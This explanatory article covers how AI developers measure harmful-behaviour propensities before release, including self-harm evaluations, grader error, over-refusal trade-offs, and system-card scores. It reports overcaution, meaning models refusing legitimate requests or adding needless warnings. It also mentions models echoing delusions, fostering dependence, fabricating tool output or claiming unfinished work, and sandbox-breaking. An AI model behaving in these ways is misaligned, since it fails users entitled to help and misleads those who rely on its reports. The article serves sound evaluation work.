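# Testing AI models for harmful behaviour before release, and deciding whether to launch

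## What is a propensity evaluation, and which harms does it cover?

A propensity evaluation measures how often an AI model shows a defined behaviour in a defined set of situations. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these evaluations before they release a new model. They give the model conversations in which a bad answer could hurt someone, then calculate the share of its responses that break the company's written policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the results in its launch decisions and publishes many of these results when it releases a model.

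Any capable model can write a farewell letter, so a test of ability would give the same result for all of them. The developer needs to know whether the model will write the letter, and for whom. It should write a good one for a user who is leaving a job after twenty years. But if a user has spent half an hour describing despair and then makes nearly the same request, the model should recognise the danger and steer them towards help. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, around conversations of the second kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, typically no single message in these conversations reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can.

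### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), whose method the first paper follows, applies the term "propensity" to biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. It measures four propensities, including a preference for red over blue. Tests for harmful behaviour cover a small part of this range.

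*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction more exact. It treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass, which would break if someone struck it. A disposition is written as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. It is a capability if it varies with features that make a task harder, such as the number of digits in a sum, and a propensity if it varies with features that make the behaviour more or less inviting. The paper's examples of the second kind of feature closely fit the farewell letter: whether the user appears malicious or vulnerable, whether the prompt presents the act as justified, and whether a refusal would seem to disappoint the user.

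On this view, a percentage from a fixed set of conversations samples the disposition at a few points but does not measure it. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that current practice fails as measurement. Their standard is demanding, and a launch team can learn something useful without meeting it. If the team tests the old and new models on the same conversations, it will learn which one misbehaves more in them. But the percentage cannot support a claim about kinds of conversation missing from the set.

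The distinction between capability and propensity predates the current papers. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed "dangerous capability evaluations" to establish whether a model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" to establish whether it had the propensity to. They were concerned with events that cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they noted that tests for bias and toxicity already existed. Today's tests on hate or self-harm are closer in subject to those bias and toxicity tests, though they are now called propensity evaluations.

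It can be hard to separate a model's tendency from its ability, because a model may give a harmless answer only because it doesn't know a harmful one. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving models two simulated tools that would do the same job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The choice between them then reflects tendency rather than skill. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged, the score for choosing them rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, even though its ability was the same. This setup isn't needed for the farewell letter, which every model can write, but it may be needed for requests for help with a crime, where a low rate of harmful answers can partly reflect ignorance.

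### Why a model cannot simply refuse

A model that refused every request about death would never write a suicide note, but it would also fail the novelist whose character leaves one, the researcher who studies such notes, and the widow who wants to write to her dead husband. A flat refusal would also do little to help a person in danger who has just told the chatbot something important.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a formula for tendencies that can go wrong in both directions:

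P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the situation calls for. The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The first factor approaches zero when θ is far below l, and the second does when θ is far above u. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the standard curve for a capability, in which a higher θ never lowers the result.

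They tested the formula on traits such as risk aversion, not on refusals, but it applies to refusals too. Let θ be the model's willingness to write the letter. θ should be high for the novelist's request and low for the request from a user in crisis. The two acceptable ranges do not overlap, so no fixed θ works for both requests, and the model has to tell the situations apart. A model that refuses everything would pass a test set containing only dangerous conversations, so such a test set cannot show whether a model makes this distinction.

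OpenAI therefore measures over-refusal alongside safety. Over-refusal includes refusing legitimate requests and burying useful answers under needless or judgemental warnings. The Astra card plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning neither quality improved at the other's expense. The company designed and ran these tests itself.

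### The harm categories

Developers sort harmful conversations into categories and score each category separately. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives a one-line description of each of the twenty categories tracked across four recent models. Eleven of them concern harmful content or sensitive conversations. The table paraphrases the descriptions of those eleven, but the legitimate requests in the right-hand column are illustrations that do not come from OpenAI.

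| Category | What counts as a failure | A legitimate request nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | A bereaved father asks why people leave notes |
| Mental health | Echoing or feeding delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | A nurse asks how to recognise mania |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot, or manipulating the user | A lonely user wants to practise small talk |
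| Violence | Graphic depictions of violence or injury that the policy forbids | A novelist wants a battle scene |
| Violent wrongdoing | Helping with violent harm or related crimes | A historian asks how a massacre came about |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Helping with illegal acts that involve no direct physical violence | A shopkeeper asks how to spot a forged cheque |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda, recruitment or other help for extremist causes | A teacher asks how recruiters approach teenagers |
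| Hate | Abusive, demeaning or violent content against protected groups | A moderator asks what a slur means |
| Harassment | Abuse or threats against people outside the hate category | A tenant wants a stern letter to a landlord |
| Sexual content | Sexual content that the policy forbids | A patient asks about sex after surgery |
| Sexual content involving minors | Forbidden sexual content that involves a minor | A parent asks how to report abuse |

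Some of the labels in this list are narrower than they sound. "Violence" means gore. A speech urging a crowd to attack its neighbours would more naturally count as violent wrongdoing, hate or extremism, depending on the target and the cause, so a good score on "violence" is little evidence of how a model handles incitement. "Mental health" covers the reinforcement of delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A user in acute distress without such beliefs would come under self-harm, if at all.

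Mental health and emotional reliance also don't fit the pattern of a forbidden request that the model should decline. For example, a user who believes strangers are sending him coded messages may ask for nothing against the rules, but the model fails if it agrees with him.

Williams and colleagues' other nine categories mostly concern the model's own honesty and diligence, such as whether it invents a tool's output or claims to have finished work it has not done. These are also propensities, but they can appear in an innocent conversation about a spreadsheet.

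There is no standard list of harm categories, even within one company. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion piece from OpenAI, tracks 19 categories, including biological risk, but has no separate category for sexual content involving minors. Sheahan and Carroll did not use their categories when they compared OpenAI's models with those of other laboratories, because companies differ in what content they permit. Two companies' percentages for "hate" may therefore refer to different behaviour. For users under 18, OpenAI adds stricter rules and separate tests, which also cover eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

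### The model, its safeguards and the product

The same conversation can produce different results depending on what the developer puts under test.

The simplest thing to test is the trained model alone. OpenAI does this with its Production Benchmarks, which are sets of difficult conversations from real use on which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI says the purpose is to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour meets the company's safety bar. Because the sets are deliberately hard, the error rates on them do not represent what ordinary users encounter.

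System-level safeguards around the model include classifiers that scan for dangerous content, crisis banners, and account checks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. For the Astra conversations about self-harm and violence with hidden intent, the company also ran a version with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from across conversations. It tested responses to users under 18 only with that age group's protections switched on.

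The consumer product, ChatGPT, also prompts teenagers to take breaks during long sessions, limits some of what they see and gives parents controls. These protections don't cover people who use the same model in another company's app. Sheahan and Carroll come closest to testing the product, since they ran their conversations through OpenAI's full set of safety systems and describe their rates as those of the deployed system.

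If a model fails when tested without safeguards, a classifier may still stop the failure from reaching users. It is easier to overlook that a good result with every safeguard on can hide a weak model, whose weakness will show wherever a safeguard is missing or fails.

### From training to release

A candidate model is a version that a developer is considering for release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a review made up of targeted tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), other checks and, more recently, deployment simulation, in which the company forecasts the candidate's behaviour by having it respond in replayed past conversations. After the review, the company can launch the model, add safeguards, restrict access, or send it back for more training. After a launch, OpenAI continues to monitor the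 same categories in real use and adjusts its safeguards.

The order is not always simple. Employees may use a model before the public does, and OpenAI required certain tests of Astra even before internal use. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that when a candidate model returns for more training, developers should fix the underlying fault, not just its scores on the available tests.

The public sees this process mainly through the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's on 3 September 2026. It covers subjects including harmful conversations, attempts to defeat the model's refusals, alignment and cyber capability. Most of its tables compare the new model with older ones, so readers can see regressions, meaning results worse than the previous model's. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests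 that combine text and images, though OpenAI calls the difference statistically insignificant. Developers also revise cards after publication, and by the end of September OpenAI had amended this one several times, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

### Tests for catastrophic capabilities

System cards also report on more severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber attacks. OpenAI covers these in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, which has published thresholds based on what a model can do. Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, it can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of hardened software and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it along the way. Reaching this level required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, even for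 internal use.

A threshold of this kind makes sense for a skill that few models have. It would be useless for the farewell letter, because any model can write one. For the everyday categories, OpenAI instead publishes the share of acceptable responses.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that to estimate how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, evaluators must also assess the system's propensity to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats both capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk. The law firm BCLP gives "lawlessness" and discriminatory bias as examples of such propensities.

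## How is a harmful behaviour turned into a score?

A propensity evaluation usually produces one percentage for each category of harm. To get it, a developer writes a policy, collects prompts, runs the model on them, has a grader label the responses, checks the grader against human experts and adds up the labels. The choices people make at each step affect the percentage. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a developer who calls a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

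The farewell letter illustrates the choices involved in scoring. Suppose a test contains four versions of the request. One user says he intends to kill himself and wants help writing the note. Another asks for a goodbye letter to his family and gives no reason. A novelist wants a suicide note for her character. A woman with a few weeks to live wants a letter for her children to open after her death.

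### Writing the policy

The policy must be precise enough that a grader can label a response without knowing anything more about the user. The rulings suggested here for the four versions are illustrations, not any company's rules.

If a user says he intends to kill himself and asks for a suicide note, the model fails if it writes one. The requirements for passing are less obvious. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records only whether a response contains disallowed content, so a one-sentence refusal that offers nothing else would probably pass. By contrast, Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". The grading policy must also cover a response that gives a helpline number and then writes the note anyway. If the instructions to the grader mention only the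 helpline, that response will pass.

The user who gives no reason may be emigrating or in danger. The scoring rule can let the model write the letter at once or require it to ask what the letter is for. The stricter rule may protect a few users, but many others would have to answer an awkward question.

The model should write the suicide note for the novelist's character. The scene should convey the character's despair but leave out working instructions for a method. The scoring rules also need to cover thin fictions, in which the character has the user's own name, age and troubles.

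The dying woman should get her letter too, and a model that answers her with a crisis line has over-refused. Her case is harder if she adds that she does not want to wait for the illness to take its course. Some countries permit assisted dying, and the people who write the test must decide whether that affects the score.

Questions like these require clinical knowledge as well as careful drafting. Anthropic advises evaluators to involve clinicians and other experts, especially for cases on the border between pass and fail.

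### Collecting prompts and generating responses

A single prompt for each version would measure little more than the model's reaction to one wording, so developers write or collect many. For its single-message test on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic writes its own prompts and sorts them into clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones. The ambiguous group includes fiction and indirect expressions of distress, so the novelist and the user who gives no reason could both fall into it. One percentage for that group would then combine results for a request that the model should nearly always fulfil with results for one that calls for caution.

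OpenAI relies more on failures it has already seen. According to its *How we measure alignment*, when the company finds a way in which a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and tracks the results over successive models. Such a set is good at catching the return of a known problem, but it doesn't test for problems nobody has noticed yet.

The developer then runs the model on the prompts. The results can depend on settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic leaves it out of these tests to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. But when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

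In a test with long conversations, the developer can also supply the earlier turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes typical test conversations as very long and "seeded with undesired behavior from past models", so the candidate model takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. In the farewell example, an older model might already have drafted most of the note, and the user now wants the last paragraph. The test measures whether the candidate changes course, not whether it would have reached the same point by itself.

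### Grading the responses

The grader is usually another language model. It is given the conversation, the response and the policy, and returns a label. The safe completion rate is the share of responses labelled as not breaking the policy. OpenAI's system cards from this period call this metric "not_unsafe".

In *GPT 5.5*, a review of a later OpenAI card, the commentator thezvi objects that the company's scores for mental health and self-harm record only whether the model violated the policy, and not whether the response helped or harmed the user, which matters most. The objection is fair because a cold refusal and a kind, useful reply to the suicidal user get the same label, so a model could become much better or worse for such people without its score changing.

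The label also doesn't record severity, so a percentage based on it doesn't show how serious the violations were. In the GPT-5 tests, the fast version of the model did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on exploitative sexual content. OpenAI researchers then reviewed the responses by hand and judged that they broke the policy but were of low severity.

Graders also make mistakes, so developers need to compare them with people. Anthropic recommends calibrating the grader against labels from human experts and publishing the rate of agreement. It also suggests reading a sample of transcripts by hand and considering a different language model for grading than the ones being tested. OpenAI reported that one GPT-5 grader, which checks facts, agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more factual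 errors than the humans did, so human labels are an imperfect standard too. OpenAI's later addendum on self-harm and mental health gives no agreement figure for its graders.

The effect of grader errors is easy to work out. Suppose the grader wrongly fails a share a of good responses and wrongly passes a share m of bad ones. If the true safe completion rate is P, the reported rate R will be

R = P(1 − a) + (1 − P)m

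For two models with true rates P₁ and P₂, the reported difference is

R₂ − R₁ = (1 − a − m)(P₂ − P₁)

If a grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers (a) and misses 20% of harmful ones (m), a true improvement from 80% to 95% safe answers appears as a rise from 80% to about 91%. The better model still ranks higher, but the gain looks smaller than it is. This assumes that the grader errs equally often on both models. If it tends to mistake a warm tone for a safe answer, it will score the warmer model too highly, and even the ranking may be wrong. The problem gets worse when real failures are very rare, because false alarms can outnumber them.

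### Adding up the labels

The last step is to divide the number of passing responses by the total, so the score depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the farewell test has 100 prompts of each version and the grader checks only for policy violations. A model that refuses everything scores 100%. A model that writes every letter without question might fail the 100 openly suicidal prompts and a few ambiguous ones, and still score above 70%. Adding more prompts from novelists could raise that figure without any change to the model. Developers therefore publish separate results for each category, though the mix of prompts within a category still affects its score.

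Chance also moves the score. If two models have safe completion rates p₁ and p₂ on n conversations each, and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A difference of more than about twice this size is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI applies such a test in the GPT-5 card, attributing the fast model's lower scores on non-violent hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors to "natural noise" but accepting that the drop on threatening hate is statistically significant. The "natural noise" explanation is less certain than it sounds, because a drop that is not significant may mean either that the model is as safe as before or that the test set is too small to show that it isn't.

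### Why OpenAI built a harder test

By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard test set for disallowed content, and OpenAI wrote that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. This is called saturation. If one model fails 2 of 500 easy prompts and its successor fails 1, the scores are 99.6% and 99.8%, a difference too small to show whether safety has improved.

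Direct requests are especially prone to this. A developer can train a model to recognise a user who states his intention and asks for a note in the same message. After that, hundreds more prompts of the same kind add very little information.

OpenAI responded by introducing the Production Benchmarks alongside an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. It built these deliberately hard sets from its models' failures. They cover several languages, as the standard set does, but unlike that set they consist mostly of conversations with many turns.

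Building a test from past failures makes it able to show differences between models again, but it also favours the new model in a comparison with the old one. The old model scores low partly because the developer chose cases that it, or similar models, had failed. Models respond with some randomness, so even the same model would probably do a little better on a second run of the conversations it happened to fail the first time. A new model benefits from this too, so some of its measured improvement comes from how the developer chose the cases.

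### The October 2025 results

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is the clearest published example. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The addendum, published on 27 October, compares the updated model with the 15 August version. The table below shows six of its thirteen categories, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

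| Category | August model | October model | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

The figures for mental health and emotional reliance are too far apart to be due to chance, and choosing hard cases probably explains at most part of the gap, so the October model does behave differently in these conversations. The self-harm results are less certain because OpenAI does not state how many conversations each set contains. By the formula above, a rise from 0.805 to 0.890 could be due to chance if each set had 100 conversations, but probably not if each had 200.

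OpenAI did not yet have its mental health and emotional reliance tests when it launched the August model. It ran them on the model afterwards, and the model scored 0.273 on mental health.

The 73% failure rate does not show that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis or mania. The addendum includes OpenAI's usual warning that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Estimating the failure rate across all ChatGPT use would require knowing how often conversations of this kind occur. If they made up one in 10,000, and ChatGPT failed in 73% of them, it would give about seven bad responses in every 100,000 conversations. ChatGPT has enough users that this could still affect many people.

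Test scores and live measurements can disagree. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next version of the default model, scored slightly worse than the October model on the mental health test. In early trials with real users, OpenAI saw a slight improvement, though with low statistical confidence.

### GPT-4o's two self-harm scores

Lawyers suing OpenAI have quoted scores of 100% and 73.5% on two self-harm tests for GPT-4o, the older model behind ChatGPT. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the complaint by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, and so created an "illusion of perfect safety scores". As evidence, they cite the GPT-5 system card, which came out after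 their son's death.

The card's description of the two test sets supports part of the argument. The standard set is saturated, so a perfect score on it is expected and is little evidence of how safe the model is in long conversations. However, the drop of 26.5 points cannot be attributed to conversation length alone. The Production Benchmarks contain longer conversations, but they are also harder by design, so OpenAI expected lower scores on them. The company also built them around failures of its existing models, including GPT-4o.

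To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to keep the request the same and change only what comes before it. The suicidal user's final message could appear alone in one condition and after fifty turns of ordinary conversation in another, with the same policy and grader for both. A lower score in the longer conversation would then be evidence that length has an effect. Such a drop is quite plausible, and Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. But the two GPT-4o scores don't show how large the drop would be.

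### One model, two cards, different scores

A model's scores can change between two cards from the same company even when the model has not changed. In November, sixteen days after the October addendum, OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 card, which again included scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. In the addendum, the self-harm intent score rose from 0.874 for the August version to 0.933 for the October version, but in the GPT-5.1 card both versions scored 0.893. The extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925 between the two versions in the addendum, but rose from 0.922 to 0.978 in the GPT-5.1 card. The August version's emotional reliance score was 0.507 in the addendum and 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 card.

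OpenAI had cautioned that the newest tests might evolve. In later cards, it also explains that comparison values come from the latest versions of older models, and that the evaluations are "subject to some variation" (the wording in the GPT-5.4 card). Here both cards identify the models by date, so changes to the test sets or graders, or chance, are more likely causes than changes to the models. The categories had certainly changed, since the November table has one row for hate where the addendum has separate rows for non-violent and threatening hate.

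Comparing scores across the two cards can easily mislead. In the November card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.950 on self-harm instructions and the October model scored 0.943, a gain of less than one point. That comparison is sound because OpenAI made both measurements for the same card. Using the October model's score of 0.890 from the addendum instead would make the gain look like six points.

Changes to tests and graders can also make scores in Anthropic's cards hard to compare. The company updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for the Claude Sonnet 5 card. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 8*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, attributes the gain to updated graders that test for crisis referral and for concerns about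 the role the AI takes on. If that is right, some of the 30-point gain may come from the change in grading rather than from safer behaviour.

### Anthropic's two rates

Anthropic's basic results are two rates from single-turn tests, in which the model responds to one message with no earlier conversation. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmlessly, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The share of harmful responses therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

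Later models did not always improve on this measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Claude Opus 5 had, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The model rarely refused benign requests, and its mental health results were similar to those of Opus 5. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it also rarely refused benign requests.

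Opus 4.1's 98.76% and the October GPT-5's 0.890 on self-harm instructions come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that Claude is the safer model. Anthropic's figure is an overall rate for single messages, while OpenAI's comes from long conversations that it chose because models had failed in them. OpenAI's models were also close to perfect on the company's own easy set. The companies also write different policies and use different graders. A curt refusal to the suicidal user would pass OpenAI's check for disallowed content, but it could fail with an Anthropic grader that expects a referral to crisis support. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same conversations and grading them under the same policy.

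### Over-refusal and Pareto improvements

A developer can always raise a safety score by making the model more cautious, which is why the second rate matters. In the farewell example, the developer could train the model to decline any request that mentions death. The model would then score very well on the suicidal user's request, but it would also refuse to help the novelist and the dying woman.

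Over-refusal tests can also be easy or hard. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of benign requests about child safety, against 0.67% for Opus 4.6. With rates this low, most of the prompts were probably easy to recognise as benign. The dying woman's letter is a harder test, because its wording resembles a suicide note. The score also depends on how over-refusal is defined. If the model writes her letter and then adds three paragraphs of crisis advice, a test that counts only refusals will record a success, but the response is an over-refusal by OpenAI's definition, which includes needless warnings.

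With two rates, developers can tell a better model from one that is only more cautious. Suppose the current model responds safely to 90% of dangerous requests and refuses 4% of legitimate ones. A candidate that scores 95% and 4% is better on one measure and no worse on the other, which makes it a Pareto improvement. A candidate that scores 98% and 12% responds safely to more dangerous requests but refuses three times as many legitimate ones. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much weight developers give to each kind of error, which the percentages do not determine.

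Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of this trade-off. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

A developer can get both gains at once if the model becomes better at telling the cases apart, or if it has more options than full help and flat refusal. OpenAI's training method for GPT-5 gives the model more options. It is called "safe-completions", which is different from the safe completion rate, a score. Earlier training taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the policy allowed the request. OpenAI found this brittle when users hid their intent. With the newer method, OpenAI trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the policy, and judges the content of the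 response instead of sorting the user's intent into two classes. The user who wants a goodbye letter and gives no reason might then get a question about what is happening and an offer to help, instead of a finished note or a refusal. OpenAI reports that, in its own comparisons, this made its models both safer and more helpful than a model trained on refusals, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

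Safeguards outside the model face the same trade-off. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. These classifiers screen requests about cybersecurity and biology, not suicide. If the claim holds and most of the requests that now get through are legitimate, the change reduces mistaken blocks without weakening protection. The number of blocked requests can't establish this, because it includes both mistaken and correct blocks.

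An average can also hide a loss for one group. Suppose a new model refuses novelists less often than the old one did, but refuses dying patients more often. If the test contains many more novelists, the over-refusal rate will fall and the developer can report a Pareto improvement, even though the patients are worse off. Separate rates for the two groups would reveal the loss, but only if the test includes patients.

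## How are models tested with users at risk of suicide?

Testing a model on single messages can miss signs of suicide risk from earlier in the conversation. For example, a user might say that he has lost his job and, over the next twenty messages, mention that he hardly sleeps and that his family would manage better without him. He then asks for help with a goodbye letter to his sister and gives no reason. If a developer tests the model on the last message only, a well-written letter counts as a good answer, because the request could come from someone who is moving abroad.

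NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The article also describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months, in an exchange of nearly 1,800 pages, while her human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

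Clinicians judge risk by combining many signals. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists explicit statements and less direct signs, such as feeling like a burden or cut off from other people. Past behaviour, especially an earlier attempt, predicts suicide best, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Risk also ranges from self-harm without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to planning and an attempt. A person can move in either direction along this range within one conversation, so a single message shows their risk at one moment at most.

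In tests with single questions, chatbots respond best when the suicide risk is very low or very high. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very-high-risk question. However, the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ statistically from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in longer conversations, using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

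### Three ways to build the conversation

Testers can write all the user's messages in advance. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used 718 such conversations at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. In 419 of them the user writes several messages, nearly always three. The model under test writes the replies, but the user's next message stays the same whatever the model says. Every model therefore receives the same messages, and clinicians control every word of them. The drawback is that the user can't react to the replies, so if the model asks him outright whether he is thinking of suicide, his next message may ignore the question. Rein and colleagues tried 18 of the scripts on four models and went ahead once at least 90% of the transitions to the user's next message still made sense.

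A simulated user, played by a second language model, reacts to what the tested model says. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a model from the Qwen family to play users in 16-turn conversations, and varies how quickly the user's distress grows and whether he also has delusions. The delusional and non-delusional versions of each user begin with the same calm messages, so the tone of the opening can't explain a later difference between them. But because simulated users react, two tested models never face quite the same conversation. A warm model may draw out a disclosure that a curt one doesn't, which makes its test harder. Running more conversations averages out random variation but doesn't remove this difference.

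Testers can also take an existing conversation, stop it in the middle and have the candidate model write the next reply, as OpenAI does with its Production Benchmarks. This lets them test the model with a long conversation history while generating only one reply. If the conversation comes from real use, the test also includes a real person's wording.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and users under 18

In the GPT-6 Astra card, the tests most similar to the letter for the sister cover hidden intent in conversations about self-harm and violence. To pass, the model must notice ambiguous signals and de-escalate. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these test sets.

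Anthropic runs single-message and multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm. It told Axios that it also uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show support to the user in real time. Tests of the model alone do not cover these classifiers.

OpenAI tests Astra separately for users under 18, in six categories:

- self-harm
- eating disorders
- emotional reliance
- sexual content
- gore
- age-restricted goods and services, together with dangerous challenges and activities

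The test conversations come from difficult cases in real use and include adversarial examples. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. If a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the model should decline romantic roleplay, avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, and encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people.

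OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors in place, so the scores don't separate the effects of the model's training from those of the surrounding system. They also apply only when the system judges the user's age correctly. If it mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult, it applies the adult rules, and the six scores don't measure how the model will treat her.

DistressBench, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, includes 209 conversations with a user under 18. The 25 models that Rein and colleagues tested scored 70.7% on these conversations and 71.0% on those with adults. The similar scores are only weak evidence that the models respond as well to minors, because the scoring criteria did not require the different resources that a minor may need. A model could score well even if it sent a child to a service for adults.

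### Transluce's simulated users

The largest independent study so far comes from Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco that studies the behaviour of AI systems. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation*, published on 31 August 2026, describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations containing over a million messages. The simulated users were experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce tested 77 variants of models from eight developers: Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The oldest model came out in May 2024 and the newest in July 2026.

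Transluce used 157 simulated users and deliberately made many of them difficult edge cases, so its percentages, like OpenAI's, do not estimate how often ordinary users get a bad response. If it spread the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each user. Reusing the same profiles lets Transluce compare models across years and developers, which nobody can do with real users because no two of them have the same conversation.

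AI graders then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the work, are more exploratory. They include creative writing about what may be the user's own suicide.

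Transluce checked its graders and simulated users with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data on real traffic. Axios' *Study* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and shared the patterns with Transluce, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce then adjusted its simulated users to write more like real ones. It also published its transcripts, user profiles, scoring rules and grader verdicts, so other researchers can look for errors in the labels.

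It is hard to make a simulated user lifelike, because a model that plays a depressed person tends to play the typical one. *The Average Patient* (2026) explains why with an upper limit on how much simulated people can differ:

H(X̂) ≤ I(Π; X̂) + Σₖ H(X̂ₖ | Π)

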